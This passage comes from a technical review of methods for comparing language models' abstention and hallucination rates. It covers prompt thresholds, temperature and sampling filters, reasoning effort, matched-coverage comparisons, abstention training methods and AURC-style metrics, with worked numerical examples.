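| 9 | run 8 plus the instruction never to abstain | effect of the system prompt on the answers |

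Coverage should fall from run 4 to run 5 and from run 6 to run 7. The model should answer few questions at 0.9 that it declined at 0.5. If either check fails, the model isn't following the threshold, and its score under a stated penalty mostly reflects how it responds to the wording.

The forced answers from run 2 then give R<sub>all</sub> and R<sub>kept</sub> for runs 1 and 3 to 7, and those from run 9 give both for run 8. Comparing runs 2 and 9 shows whether an honesty or brevity instruction changed the risk at full coverage. Some answers will differ between any two runs by chance, so it helps to repeat run 2 to see how large that difference is.

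Two models given the same prompt can still differ in how readily they answer, so using a single prompt is not fairer than using a grid. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.75, Phi-4 abstained on 40 percent of Moon's questions and OLMo 2 32B on 98 percent. A reader who saw only those two points would be comparing a model that answers most questions with one that answers almost none.

Picking a different prompt for each model is also unsafe. The threshold prompt that worked on GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, so Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100 percent. That was reasonable for studying whether Gemma can follow a threshold, but in a comparison of two models it would favor whichever one the evaluator had tried more prompts on. Running the whole grid on both models avoids this bias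 if the evaluator publishes every point.

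## What temperature, repeated sampling and reasoning effort change

A model's operating point also depends on settings outside the prompt, such as how random the sampling is, how many answers are sampled and how long the model reasons before it replies. Evaluators often leave these settings at their defaults, which differ between models.

### How temperature moves coverage

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score z. The software converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token. Temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the standard formula:

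p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T).

Setting the temperature to T is the same as raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. At T = 0, the software picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose the first token of a model's response to one question decides whether it answers or abstains, and the model abstains with probability 0.4 at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5, that probability falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31. At T = 2, it rises to 0.45. Under greedy decoding, the model always answers.

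If the probability of abstaining had been 0.6, the model would have abstained every time under greedy decoding. The effect on total coverage therefore depends on how many questions have an abstention probability above 0.5 and how many have one below it. With 300 questions at 0.4 and 100 at 0.6, the model abstains about 180 times at T = 1 and 100 times at T = 0.

Greedy decoding can produce an answer when abstaining is more likely. If an abstention could start with any of three words, each with a probability of 0.2, and the answer starts with one word that has a probability of 0.4, greedy decoding selects the answer, although the total probability of abstaining is 0.6.

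### Measurements of temperature

The clearest reported effect comes from *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), which ran each question ten times per setting and found that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, for every model and dataset. But it tested each model only on questions the model had already answered correctly, so accuracy could hardly rise, and the test left out questions that a model gets wrong at a low temperature but sometimes right at a higher one.

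Studies that kept all the questions found much smaller effects. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four open models on 1,094 questions. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a point for each model, and the ranking stayed the same. The *HalluHard* benchmark (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models made unsupported claims in conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was 60.0 percent at a temperature of 0 and 59.6 percent at 1. For GLM-4.7, it was 77.1 and 77.5 percent.

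*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents, at four temperatures with eight runs each. Some questions were about things the documents never mentioned, so any specific answer was a fabrication. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60 percent of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, usually by a small margin, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53 percent.

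Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models, but the number of models that did best above zero is weak evidence for that. Three of the four settings were above zero, so if temperature had no effect, one of those three would still be best about 75 percent of the time.

Roig's results on endless repetition are more convincing. With documents of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the length limit in 14 percent of its replies at a temperature of 0 and in 2 percent at a temperature of 1. Decoding at a temperature of 0 is greedy, so the model cannot leave a loop once the repeated text has become the most likely continuation.

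None of these results directly shows how temperature changes abstention on ordinary factual questions. Coverage could have shifted even though accuracy changed little.

A temperature setting may also have no effect. Ling and colleagues found that the online services for only two models in their study applied the setting. The other models' answers had the same distribution at temperatures 0 and 2. Fan and colleagues could not set the temperature for GPT models, and they kept Gemini 3 at 1.0 because Google warns that lower values can cause looping.

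A temperature of 0 does not guarantee the same result twice. At that setting, Roig measured fabrication rates of 24.0 and 21.6 percent for Qwen3 235B on two servers of the same type. For DeepSeek V3.1, the rate was 6 percent on one type of hardware and 14 percent on another, probably because the servers ran different versions of the same software.

### A filter that draws two answers

A program can also sample several answers from the model and use them to decide what to release. The program and model together form a different system from the model alone, with its own compute requirements and operating points.

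Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program returned the first answer. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know". The prompt stated no scoring rule. The other rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and net score. Each pair of figures shows the result without the filter, then with it.

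| Model | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Wrong share of the answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% | 77% |

The filter was good at choosing which answers to withhold for all four models. Withholding answers at random would have given a share of wrong answers equal to the original risk, between 28 and 49 percent. Accuracy fell for every model, so each would score lower with the filter on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

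The filter also changed the ranking. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 had the second-highest net score, with 7 points per 100 questions compared with 5 for GPT-5 and 2 for Grok 4. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 came last with 14, behind GPT-5 with 28 and Grok 4 with 21. Claude Opus 4.5 was already declining a third of the questions, so there were fewer wrong answers for the filter to remove. Comparing one model with the filter to another without it would be even more misleading.

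The filter either releases an answer unchanged or withholds it, so it moves a model along a curve and can't raise accuracy at full coverage. Agreement between two draws is a confidence score with only two values, and semantic entropy refines it by using more draws. The useful comparison is between the filter and the model alone when the prompt states a threshold. The next table gives points per question, first for the filter with no rule stated and then for the stated threshold with no filter. The filter scores at penalties of 3 and 9 come from rounded figures and may be off by up to 0.03 and 0.09, respectively.

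| Model | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.52, +0.46 | +0.34, −0.05 | −0.20, −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | +0.28, +0.18 | 0.00, −0.31 | −0.84, −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | +0.21, +0.22 | −0.09, −0.17 | −0.99, −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.14, +0.14 | −0.26, −0.20 | −1.46, −1.01 |

For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the filter did better at every penalty, although the models weren't told the penalty. This doesn't prove that filtering by agreement gives them a better curve. The filter may only have moved further along the same curve by withholding more answers. Gemini's three scores under stated thresholds are consistent with this, if its coverage there was much closer to full than the filter's. Settling the question would require comparing replies to individual questions at equal coverage.

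For Grok 4, the filter matched the stated threshold at a penalty of 1 and beat it at 3 and 9. For Claude Opus 4.5, the filter did no better than the stated threshold, even though the filter needs two answers and a judgment per question and the threshold needs only one answer. Combining the filter with the stated threshold gave the best net score for all four models, from 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro.

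Kalai and colleagues also tried a version that does change the answers. When prompted never to abstain, each model picked the better of its two answers. Accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points for every model, which improved the full-coverage end of the curve.

Temperature affects the filter more directly than it affects a single answer. Under strict greedy decoding, the two draws would be identical, so the filter would withhold nothing. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that, at higher temperatures, the samples generally all agreed in meaning on fewer questions. Discrimination did not improve consistently, so a higher temperature may lower a filter's coverage without making it better at finding errors.

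### Majority voting

Majority voting also draws several answers but releases the most common one. It keeps coverage high and changes which answers the system gives.

Suppose a single draw from a model gives the right answer to a question 40 percent of the time and each of six different wrong answers 10 percent of the time. A filter that answers only when two draws agree will answer in 22 percent of cases and be right in 73 percent of those. The most common answer among many draws is almost always right.

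On another question, the model gives the same wrong answer 70 percent of the time and the right one 30 percent. The filter answers in 58 percent of cases, and 84 percent of those answers are wrong. A vote over many draws is almost always wrong. Voting therefore raises accuracy only if the right answer is the most common one on enough of the questions. Neither method catches an error that the model makes consistently.

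If abstentions count as votes, majority voting shifts coverage much as a lower temperature does. A model that abstains on a question 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives one fixed answer will abstain in 32 percent of majority votes over five samples.

### Reasoning effort

Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and their developers offer settings for how much they reason, such as low, high, xhigh and max. On AA-Omniscience, which tests recall, extra effort adds little accuracy. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5's accuracy as 37.4 percent on low effort and 38.9 percent on medium.

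More effort can still change how often a model answers. In the October 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Opus 5.5 third for accuracy at xhigh effort, with 66 percent, and second for net score at max effort, with 48. At xhigh, its net score is outside the top three and so is at most 46, which means its error rate is at least about 20 percent. At max, its accuracy is outside the top three and so is at most 66 percent, which means its error rate is at most about 18 percent. The extra reasoning made the model answer fewer questions and get fewer wrong, but it did not get more right.

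Other models show smaller differences. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5 had 60 percent accuracy and a net score of 35 on the original edition at xhigh effort, and 61 percent and 37 at max. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh. These gaps are close to the rounding error, but so are some gaps between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was only 1.8 points more accurate than Claude Fable 5 at max effort. Testing two versions at different effort levels could hide a difference of that size or make one appear where none exists.

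Longer replies make the effect of reasoning harder to interpret. In HalluHard, a second model asks two follow-up questions after each opening question, and the prompt requires a citation for every factual claim. A grading program looks up the cited sources, reads their full text where it can, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims counted as hallucinated, except in coding, where it is the share of replies with an invented package, import or function. The table shows results for the legal questions. The last two columns are approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

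| Model and effort | Claims extracted | Hallucination rate | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 46.4% | 679 | 588 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 1,449 | 28.8% | 1,032 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | 979 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 25.7% | 1,097 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 46.2% | 637 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | 768 | 621 |
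| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 44.8% | 803 | 651 |

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than it did without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 made more claims of both kinds as effort rose, and its error rate stayed nearly the same. The true increase may be larger, because Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims per reply.

On 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. The effect of reasoning on coverage therefore varies by model, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction to all of them afterward.

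### Search and fallback models

Web search lets a system answer from documents it has just found, so the test no longer measures how well the model answers from its training alone. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1 percent on SimpleQA. On HalluHard, search reversed the ranking of two models.

| Hallucination rate | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
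|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2's average rate was 6 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5's without search but 8 points higher with it. Part of this reversal may come from what each system retrieves. Fan and colleagues observed that GPT more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the links, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28 to 6 percent, but the sources still did not support 52 percent of its claims.

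A fallback model also changes the system. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded that Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Claude Fable 5 on about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. If the share on AA-Omniscience were similar, the fallback could change accuracy more than any of the effort settings above.

### Which settings to fix, which to vary, and how often to repeat

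| Setting | Main comparison | Additional runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | each developer's recommended value, stated | 0 and 1, where the service applies the setting |
| Answers drawn per question | one for every model | the same filter or vote on every model |
| Reasoning effort | the level planned for actual use | lowest and highest level of each model |
| Web search | off, to compare what the models know | on for every model, to compare services |
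| Fallback model | off, or its replies counted as policy refusals | on, to compare services |
| Model version, software and length limit | fixed and recorded | none |

Setting every model to a temperature of 0 can push some models into loops and has no effect on others, so it is not necessarily fairer than using recommended values. An evaluator can quickly check whether the setting has an effect by asking a few questions 20 times each at a low and a high temperature and seeing whether the answers vary more at the higher one. With open models, an evaluator can hold nearly everything constant. Moon, for example, used greedy decoding, exact versions of the weights and a limit of 256 new tokens for most models.

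The number of repeats needed depends on the number of questions. In the worst case, every question is a coin toss between two outcomes, such as answering and abstaining. One run of 1,000 questions then gives a coverage figure with a standard error of 1.6 points from sampling alone. Four runs, a reasonable minimum when the models differ by only a few points, reduce it to 0.8 points. With 200 questions, the same precision takes 20 runs. At a temperature of 0, at least two runs are still worthwhile, preferably on different days, to reveal any variation from the servers.

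## Comparing models at a matched operating point

Two models given the same prompt and sampling settings usually answer different shares of the questions, so the difference between their risks depends on how readily each one answers as well as on how good it is. To remove the effect of how readily they answer, an evaluator can adjust one or both models until they have the same coverage, risk or penalty for an error, and then compare what still differs.

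### Equal coverage, equal risk and equal penalty

Comparing models at equal coverage suits a task that needs a set number of answers, such as filling in 500 of the 1,000 blank entries in a database. The better model is the one that makes fewer mistakes in the 500 entries it fills in.

Comparing models at equal risk suits applications with a limit on errors, such as a reference site that accepts at most 5 percent wrong answers. The better model answers more questions within that limit.

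Comparing models at an equal penalty suits someone who can say how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a correct one does. If that ratio is L, each model answers when its chance of being right is above t = L / (1 + L), and the model with the higher score is preferred. The models may differ in both coverage and risk.

In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett study similar problems for programs that flag cases such as fraud. A team may have time to check only a fixed number of cases, may have to keep false alarms under a limit, or may know the cost of each kind of error. Their opening example compares three programs under three limits on false alarms, and a different program is best under each limit.

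The same can happen with language models. Suppose models V and W each answer 1,000 questions in a forced-answer run, and a threshold then withholds their less confident answers.

| Coverage | V: wrong answers | V: risk | W: wrong answers | W: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 2% | 24 | 8% |
| 50% | 100 | 20% | 60 | 12% |
| 70% | 231 | 33% | 140 | 20% |
| 100% | 480 | 48% | 400 | 40% |

At 30 percent coverage, V has the lower risk. At 20 percent risk, W answers 700 questions and V only 500. With a penalty of 1, W scores 420 points and V scores 300, each at its best setting in the table. With a penalty of 9, V scores 240 and W scores 60. V begins to outscore W at a penalty of about 2.7.

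These results disagree because the curves cross. If V's curve lay below W's everywhere, V would win all three comparisons, provided that each model used its best threshold. When models set their own thresholds, the one with the better curve can still receive a larger penalty by answering too many questions.

Terven and colleagues use a form of the score that contains all three quantities:

score per question = coverage × (1 − risk − t).

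A correct answer earns 1 − t here and a wrong one loses t, which is the earlier scale divided by 1 + L. Lower risk always gives a higher score at equal coverage, but higher coverage at equal risk raises the score only if that risk is below 1 − t. With a penalty of 9, that limit is 10 percent, so W's 700 answers at 20 percent risk would score lower than V's 500 at the same risk. Anyone matching on risk should therefore choose a level that is acceptable for the intended use.

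The choice of whether to match risk or coverage also affects how large a difference looks. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compares languages within a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. On MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants, at a risk of 5 percent, coverage was 80 percent for English, 14 points higher than for the average language. At 50 percent coverage, the average language's risk was only 2 points higher than that of English. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in risk corresponds to a large difference in coverage.

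Matching on risk may also be impossible. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, no threshold brought the risk down to 5 percent in any language. Matching at 50 percent coverage was still possible, and the risk there was 8 percent for English and 29 percent for Urdu, the highest of any language.

### A procedure for equal coverage

When a model can decline to answer, coverage is usually the easiest quantity to match. A program can lower a model's coverage by withholding more of its answers, but it can't recover answers the model never gave.

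1. Run both models at their native points, and record the coverage and risk of the one that answers less.
2. Give each of the other model's answers a confidence score.
3. On separate questions of the same kind, find the threshold at which the second model's coverage equals the first model's.
4. Apply that threshold to the test questions, check that coverage agrees, and compare risk.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with another confidence score.

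Applying the same threshold to both systems does not replace step 3, because the same threshold can give very different coverages. In a test on TriviaQA by Terven and colleagues, P(True) released 0.1 percent of the answers at a threshold of 0.85, while their trained selector released 20.9 percent. At 0.65 the coverages happened to be close, at about 40 and 41 percent, so the risks of 23.0 and 16.2 percent can be compared fairly.

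Choosing the threshold on separate questions matters most when models are matched on risk, because finding the threshold for a given risk requires knowing how the answers were graded. A search on the test questions will favor a threshold at which the model happened to make few errors. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, instead chose thresholds on separate data and measured the resulting error rate.

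A threshold for coverage depends only on the confidence scores, so choosing it on the test questions leaves less to gain from luck. Zhang and colleagues did not use separate questions to set it. If the model that answered less gave k answers on the test questions, they took the other model's k most confident answers, which made coverage exactly equal. A threshold set on 500 separate questions would typically miss a coverage target of 37 percent by about 2 percentage points. But someone who plans to use the threshold on new questions needs to know about that error, and taking the top k hides it.

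The separate questions also have to resemble the test questions. Terven and colleagues rescaled their confidence scores using TriviaQA and then applied the same rescaling to NQ-Open. If the scores had still been accurate, a threshold of 0.65 would have kept risk below 35 percent. The actual risk was 63.2 percent with P(True) and 45.7 percent with the selector.

Ties in the confidence score can change the result as much as the choice of model. Suppose the second model must answer 368 of 1,000 questions to match the first. It has 300 answers above a certain score, 90 of them wrong, and another 200 exactly at that score, 80 of them wrong. It needs 68 of those 200. If a program takes them in file order, from 0 to 68 of them could be wrong, so the risk could be between 24.5 and 42.9 percent.

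Zhang and colleagues draw at random from the tied answers. Averaging over all possible draws removes the effect of luck and gives 68 × 80 / 200 = 27.2 wrong answers, for a risk of 31.8 percent. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* instead admits all tied answers at once, as an ordinary threshold would. In this example, coverage would jump from 30 to 50 percent, so no coverage between those values could be matched exactly.

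Comparing models at one coverage doesn't show how they compare at others. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models that flag harmful content, withholding half of each model's decisions. When that half was chosen at random, Gemma 2 9B had a risk of 17.3 percent and Qwen2.5-7B 20.5 percent. When the least confident half was withheld, both had a risk of 8.4 percent. A second comparison at a matched coverage near 100 percent can reveal such a change in the gap between models. It may be unnecessary, since *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that models checking scientific claims mostly differed by shifts along similar curves.

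### Abstention training at matched coverage

Zhang and colleagues used equal coverage to find out what a model gains from being trained to abstain. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions, which consists of search-engine queries. They applied three training methods to each pair of model and question set:

- R-Tuning trains the model on correct answers followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model had originally got the question right. A reply marked unsure counts as an abstention.
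- TruthRL gives abstentions a fixed reward between those for correct and wrong answers, here −0.5, 0 or 0.5.
- UCPO distinguishes the same three outcomes but keeps recalculating the value of an abstention during training, to stop the model from settling into one habit.

They compared each trained model with two kinds of filtered system. One was the starting model with an outside confidence score. The other, which they call TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), was a copy trained on the same data for accuracy alone and then filtered the same way. The table gives average risk in percent over the nine pairs of model and question set, with coverage matched separately in each pair.

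| Coverage matched to | Risk of that method | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, reward 0.5 | 28.1 | 31.4 | 31.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 25.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

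R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than filtering the starting model. TruthRL did 3 to 5 points better than the filtered starting model, but TAPS with a probe had a lower average risk than TruthRL at all three rewards. The grading is unlikely to explain these differences. On a sample of 300 outputs, the grader agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time for the starting models, 90 percent for the accuracy-trained ones and 92 percent for TruthRL.

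TAPS with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of the 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. That lead depends on Qwen3-8B, where TAPS won all nine comparisons. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, it won only eight of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons also overlap, because TruthRL's coverage barely changed with the reward in most cases. These results suggest that TAPS is clearly better on Qwen3-8B and that the two methods are about equal on the other two models.

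The filtered system can also help compare two models that each have only a native point. On TriviaQA, Llama trained with UCPO had 74.2 percent coverage and 7.4 percent risk. Trained with TruthRL and a reward of 0, it had 90.1 percent coverage and 10.8 percent risk. Neither point dominates, because UCPO had both lower risk and lower coverage. At the same two coverages, TAPS with a probe had risks of 6.0 and 10.8 percent. UCPO's risk was therefore 1.4 percentage points above the TAPS curve and TruthRL's was almost exactly on it, so UCPO's lower risk came from answering fewer questions.

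### Answering ability and distinguishing ability

Zhang and colleagues also split risk at matched coverage into two parts. Suppose the starting model answers all N questions with risk r<sub>0</sub>. Training or filtering then reduces coverage to c. The number of wrong answers can fall because the system corrects some of them (minus any correct answers that it spoils) or because it withholds them. Subtracting both from the original number of wrong answers and dividing by the cN answers that remain gives

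r(c) = r<sub>0</sub> / c − G<sub>ans</sub> − G<sub>dis</sub> × (1 − c) / c.

Answering ability, G<sub>ans</sub>, is the net number of corrected answers as a share of the answers given. Distinguishing ability, G<sub>dis</sub>, is the share of the withheld questions that the starting model had answered wrongly. A filter does not change the answers, so its G<sub>ans</sub> is zero.

The next table applies the formula to Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, using counts per 1,000 questions calculated from the published rates. The starting model gets 398 wrong. Each system gives 727 answers and withholds 273.

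| System | Wrong answers withheld | Net answers corrected | Wrong answers left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, token probability | 119 | 0 | 279 | 38% |
| Filter, P(True) | 206 | 0 | 192 | 26% |
| Filter, semantic entropy | 237 | 0 | 161 | 22% |
| TruthRL | 235 | 45 | 118 | 16% |

The gap between TruthRL and semantic entropy is 6 points, all of it due to better answers, because filtering by semantic entropy works just as well for choosing what to withhold. But the gap between TruthRL and the token-probability filter is 22 points, and someone who saw only that comparison might well conclude that training had taught the model when to abstain.

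The averages over all nine pairs of model and question set follow the same pattern. The starting model had been wrong on 84.3 percent of the questions that TruthRL withheld and 84.6 percent of those that the semantic-entropy filter withheld. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in every pair and averaged 5.1 points. That is why training for accuracy and filtering afterward can compete with it. Accuracy training lowered the risk of a filtered system in 81 of the 90 matched comparisons, by 3.6 points on average.

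G<sub>dis</sub> scores TruthRL's abstentions using the starting model's answers. The trained model may have learned the correct answers to some questions that the starting model got wrong. If it still declines to answer them, G<sub>dis</sub> counts those abstentions as good. Nobody can check for this from the replies, because abstentions contain no answers.

The formula gives an exact split only when both systems come from the same starting model. For two unrelated models, an evaluator can apply it to each one's forced-answer run with G<sub>ans</sub> set to zero. At 50 percent coverage in the earlier example, 76 percent of V's withheld answers were wrong, compared with 68 percent of W's. V still has the higher risk, 20 percent against 12. Its lower forced-answer accuracy adds 16 points to the difference, and its better G<sub>dis</sub> subtracts 8. But part of that advantage comes from V having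 more wrong answers to withhold, so comparing models with different forced-answer accuracy requires a further adjustment.

### Mixing two settings

A model's measured points often leave wide gaps. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8 percent of the questions with no rule stated and 98.5 percent when told always to answer, with nothing measured in between. A system can still operate there by choosing at random, for each question, which of the two prompts to use. If it uses the second prompt with probability q, then on average

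correct = (1 − q) × correct<sub>1</sub> + q × correct<sub>2</sub>,

and the same holds for wrong answers. On a chart with wrong answers on one axis and correct answers on the other, changing q from 0 to 1 traces the straight line between the two points. Provost and Fawcett proved the equivalent result for the ROC curve, with a weighted coin that picks one of two classifiers for each case.

Mixing prompts can raise one model's coverage to match another's without a confidence score. With no rule stated, o4-mini answered 97.4 percent of the SimpleQA questions. GPT-5-mini reaches the same coverage if it gets the always-answer prompt 98.2 percent of the time. It would then be correct on 21.7 percent of the questions and wrong on 75.7 percent, compared with 20.6 and 76.8 percent for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's risk was 22 points lower than o4-mini's at their native operating points, but only about 1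 point lower at matched coverage, a difference that could be noise unless a significance test shows otherwise.

The risk of a mix of two prompts has to be calculated from its correct and wrong answers, not by averaging the prompts' risks. A half-and-half mix of GPT-5-mini's two prompts has 67.7 percent coverage and a risk of 72.1 percent. Averaging the two risks would give 67.2 percent, which is too low because the always-answer prompt has the higher risk and supplies most of the answers.

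The line is a lower bound on what a system can achieve, since choosing between the two settings with a good confidence score may do better than choosing at random. If a new prompt or setting gives fewer correct answers than the line at the same number of wrong ones, it is worse than a random mix of two existing settings.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) studied six commercial routers, programs that send each query to one of several language models to save money. It compared their accuracy with that of choosing randomly between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same average cost. None of the routers beat the random choice in any of 14 settings, and the worst was 10.5 points less accurate.

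Mixing two settings can match coverage or risk, but it can't beat the better setting on a score with a fixed penalty, because the mix's score is the weighted average of the two settings' scores. Few people would want to use a mixed system, since it might answer a question once and decline it the next time for no reason. Mixing is useful in comparisons because it shows that a model can operate between two measured points.

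### Default settings and matched settings

Most people who use a chatbot never see a threshold or a system prompt, so one could reasonably object that a matched comparison tests models at settings nobody uses, and that models should be compared at their default settings.

Someone who can't change the models' settings can compare them as they are, without matching, using a penalty that fits the use. Suppose V's developer sets it to answer 30 percent of questions and W's developer sets it to answer 70 percent. With a penalty of 3, V earns 276 points per 1,000 questions and W earns 140, so V is the better choice by 136 points.

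But the result is weak evidence of which model is better. If W answered 50 percent of the questions instead, it would earn 260 points, and V's lead would fall to 16. Most of the difference came from W's default threshold, which a company building a product on W could correct with a filter, or W's developer could correct in the next update.

A model's defaults also vary, which weakens the objection. The same model may have a different system prompt or level of reasoning effort in an app than in the API, and even asking for a short reply can change how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues ran four frontier models on default settings and warned that this was "not a controlled evaluation across models", because they had not tuned the models or accounted for differences in cost.

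Someone choosing a finished product should use the default comparison and repeat it after each update. A developer who can set a threshold should use the matched comparison, at the coverage, risk or penalty that the product requires. Anyone who wants to credit a model's training for its lower rate of false answers should also use the matched comparison.

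## Comparing models that know different amounts

Comparing models at equal coverage removes the effect of how readily each one answers, but not the effect of how much each one knows. Every model has its own knowledge boundary, which divides the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. A model that knows more has fewer opportunities to give a false answer, so it can have lower risk and a lower error rate without being better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

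Suppose models A and B face the same 1,000 questions. A knows the answers to 700 and B to 400. Both models decline 5 percent of the questions they know and 60 percent of those they don't, and they answer the rest of the unknown ones wrongly.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, declined | 665, 120, 215 | 380, 240, 380 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions (error rate) | 12% | 24% |
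| Wrong answers as a share of answered questions (risk) | 15% | 39% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 36% | 39% |
| Wrong answers as a share of unknown questions | 40% | 40% |
| Unknown questions as a share of declined questions | 84% | 95% |

B looks much worse on both error rate and risk because it has twice as many unknown questions. AA-Omniscience uses the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, which gives the two models similar scores. But the denominator includes known questions that the model declined, and these make up a larger share of it as the model's knowledge grows. A model with the same habits that knew 900 of the questions would score 28 percent.

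Only the share of unknown questions answered wrongly is the same for both models. The last row, which corresponds to distinguishing ability, even favors B, because B has more unknown questions to decline. In *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the hallucination rate is 100 minus the task score. If the task score is accuracy, the hallucination rate is 33.5 percent for A and 62 percent for B, so it ranks the models the same way accuracy does.

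The same coverage can be harder for one model than for another. At 62 percent coverage, A could answer 620 questions that it knows. B knows only 400, so it would have to answer at least 220 that it doesn't know, and its risk would be at least 35 percent. In general, if a model knows a share k of the questions and its coverage c is higher than k, its risk is at least 1 − k/c.

### How accuracy affects the area under the curve

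AURC has the same problem. Perfect selection would give A an AURC of 0.050 and B 0.233, by the formula from Geifman and colleagues, while random withholding would give them 0.30 and 0.60. A could therefore beat B even if A's confidence score were mediocre and B's were perfect. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that an AURC of 0.05 can be ideal for one model and no better than chance for another. A would need perfect selection to reach it, but a model with 95 percent accuracy would get it by withholding answers at random.

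The effect of accuracy is easiest to see when both models have equally good confidence scores. Suppose that for both models, at any threshold, the share of right answers that pass is the fourth root of the share of wrong answers that pass. Both models then have an AUROC of 0.80, and a threshold that lets half the right answers pass also lets about 6 percent of the wrong ones pass.

| Measure | Model A, 70% accuracy | Model B, 40% accuracy |
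|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.118 | 0.344 |
| Excess AURC | 0.067 | 0.111 |
| Normalized AURC | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| AUGRC | 0.087 | 0.228 |

B's AURC is nearly three times A's, although their scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. Excess AURC removes most of the gap. Normalized AURC, which Cattelan and Silva proposed, divides excess AURC by the excess that random withholding would give, leaving only a small difference. Traub and colleagues' AUGRC formula reduces to 1 − AUROC after subtracting its value under perfect selection and dividing out the accuracy terms. AUROC is therefore the simplest choice for comparing discrimination alone.

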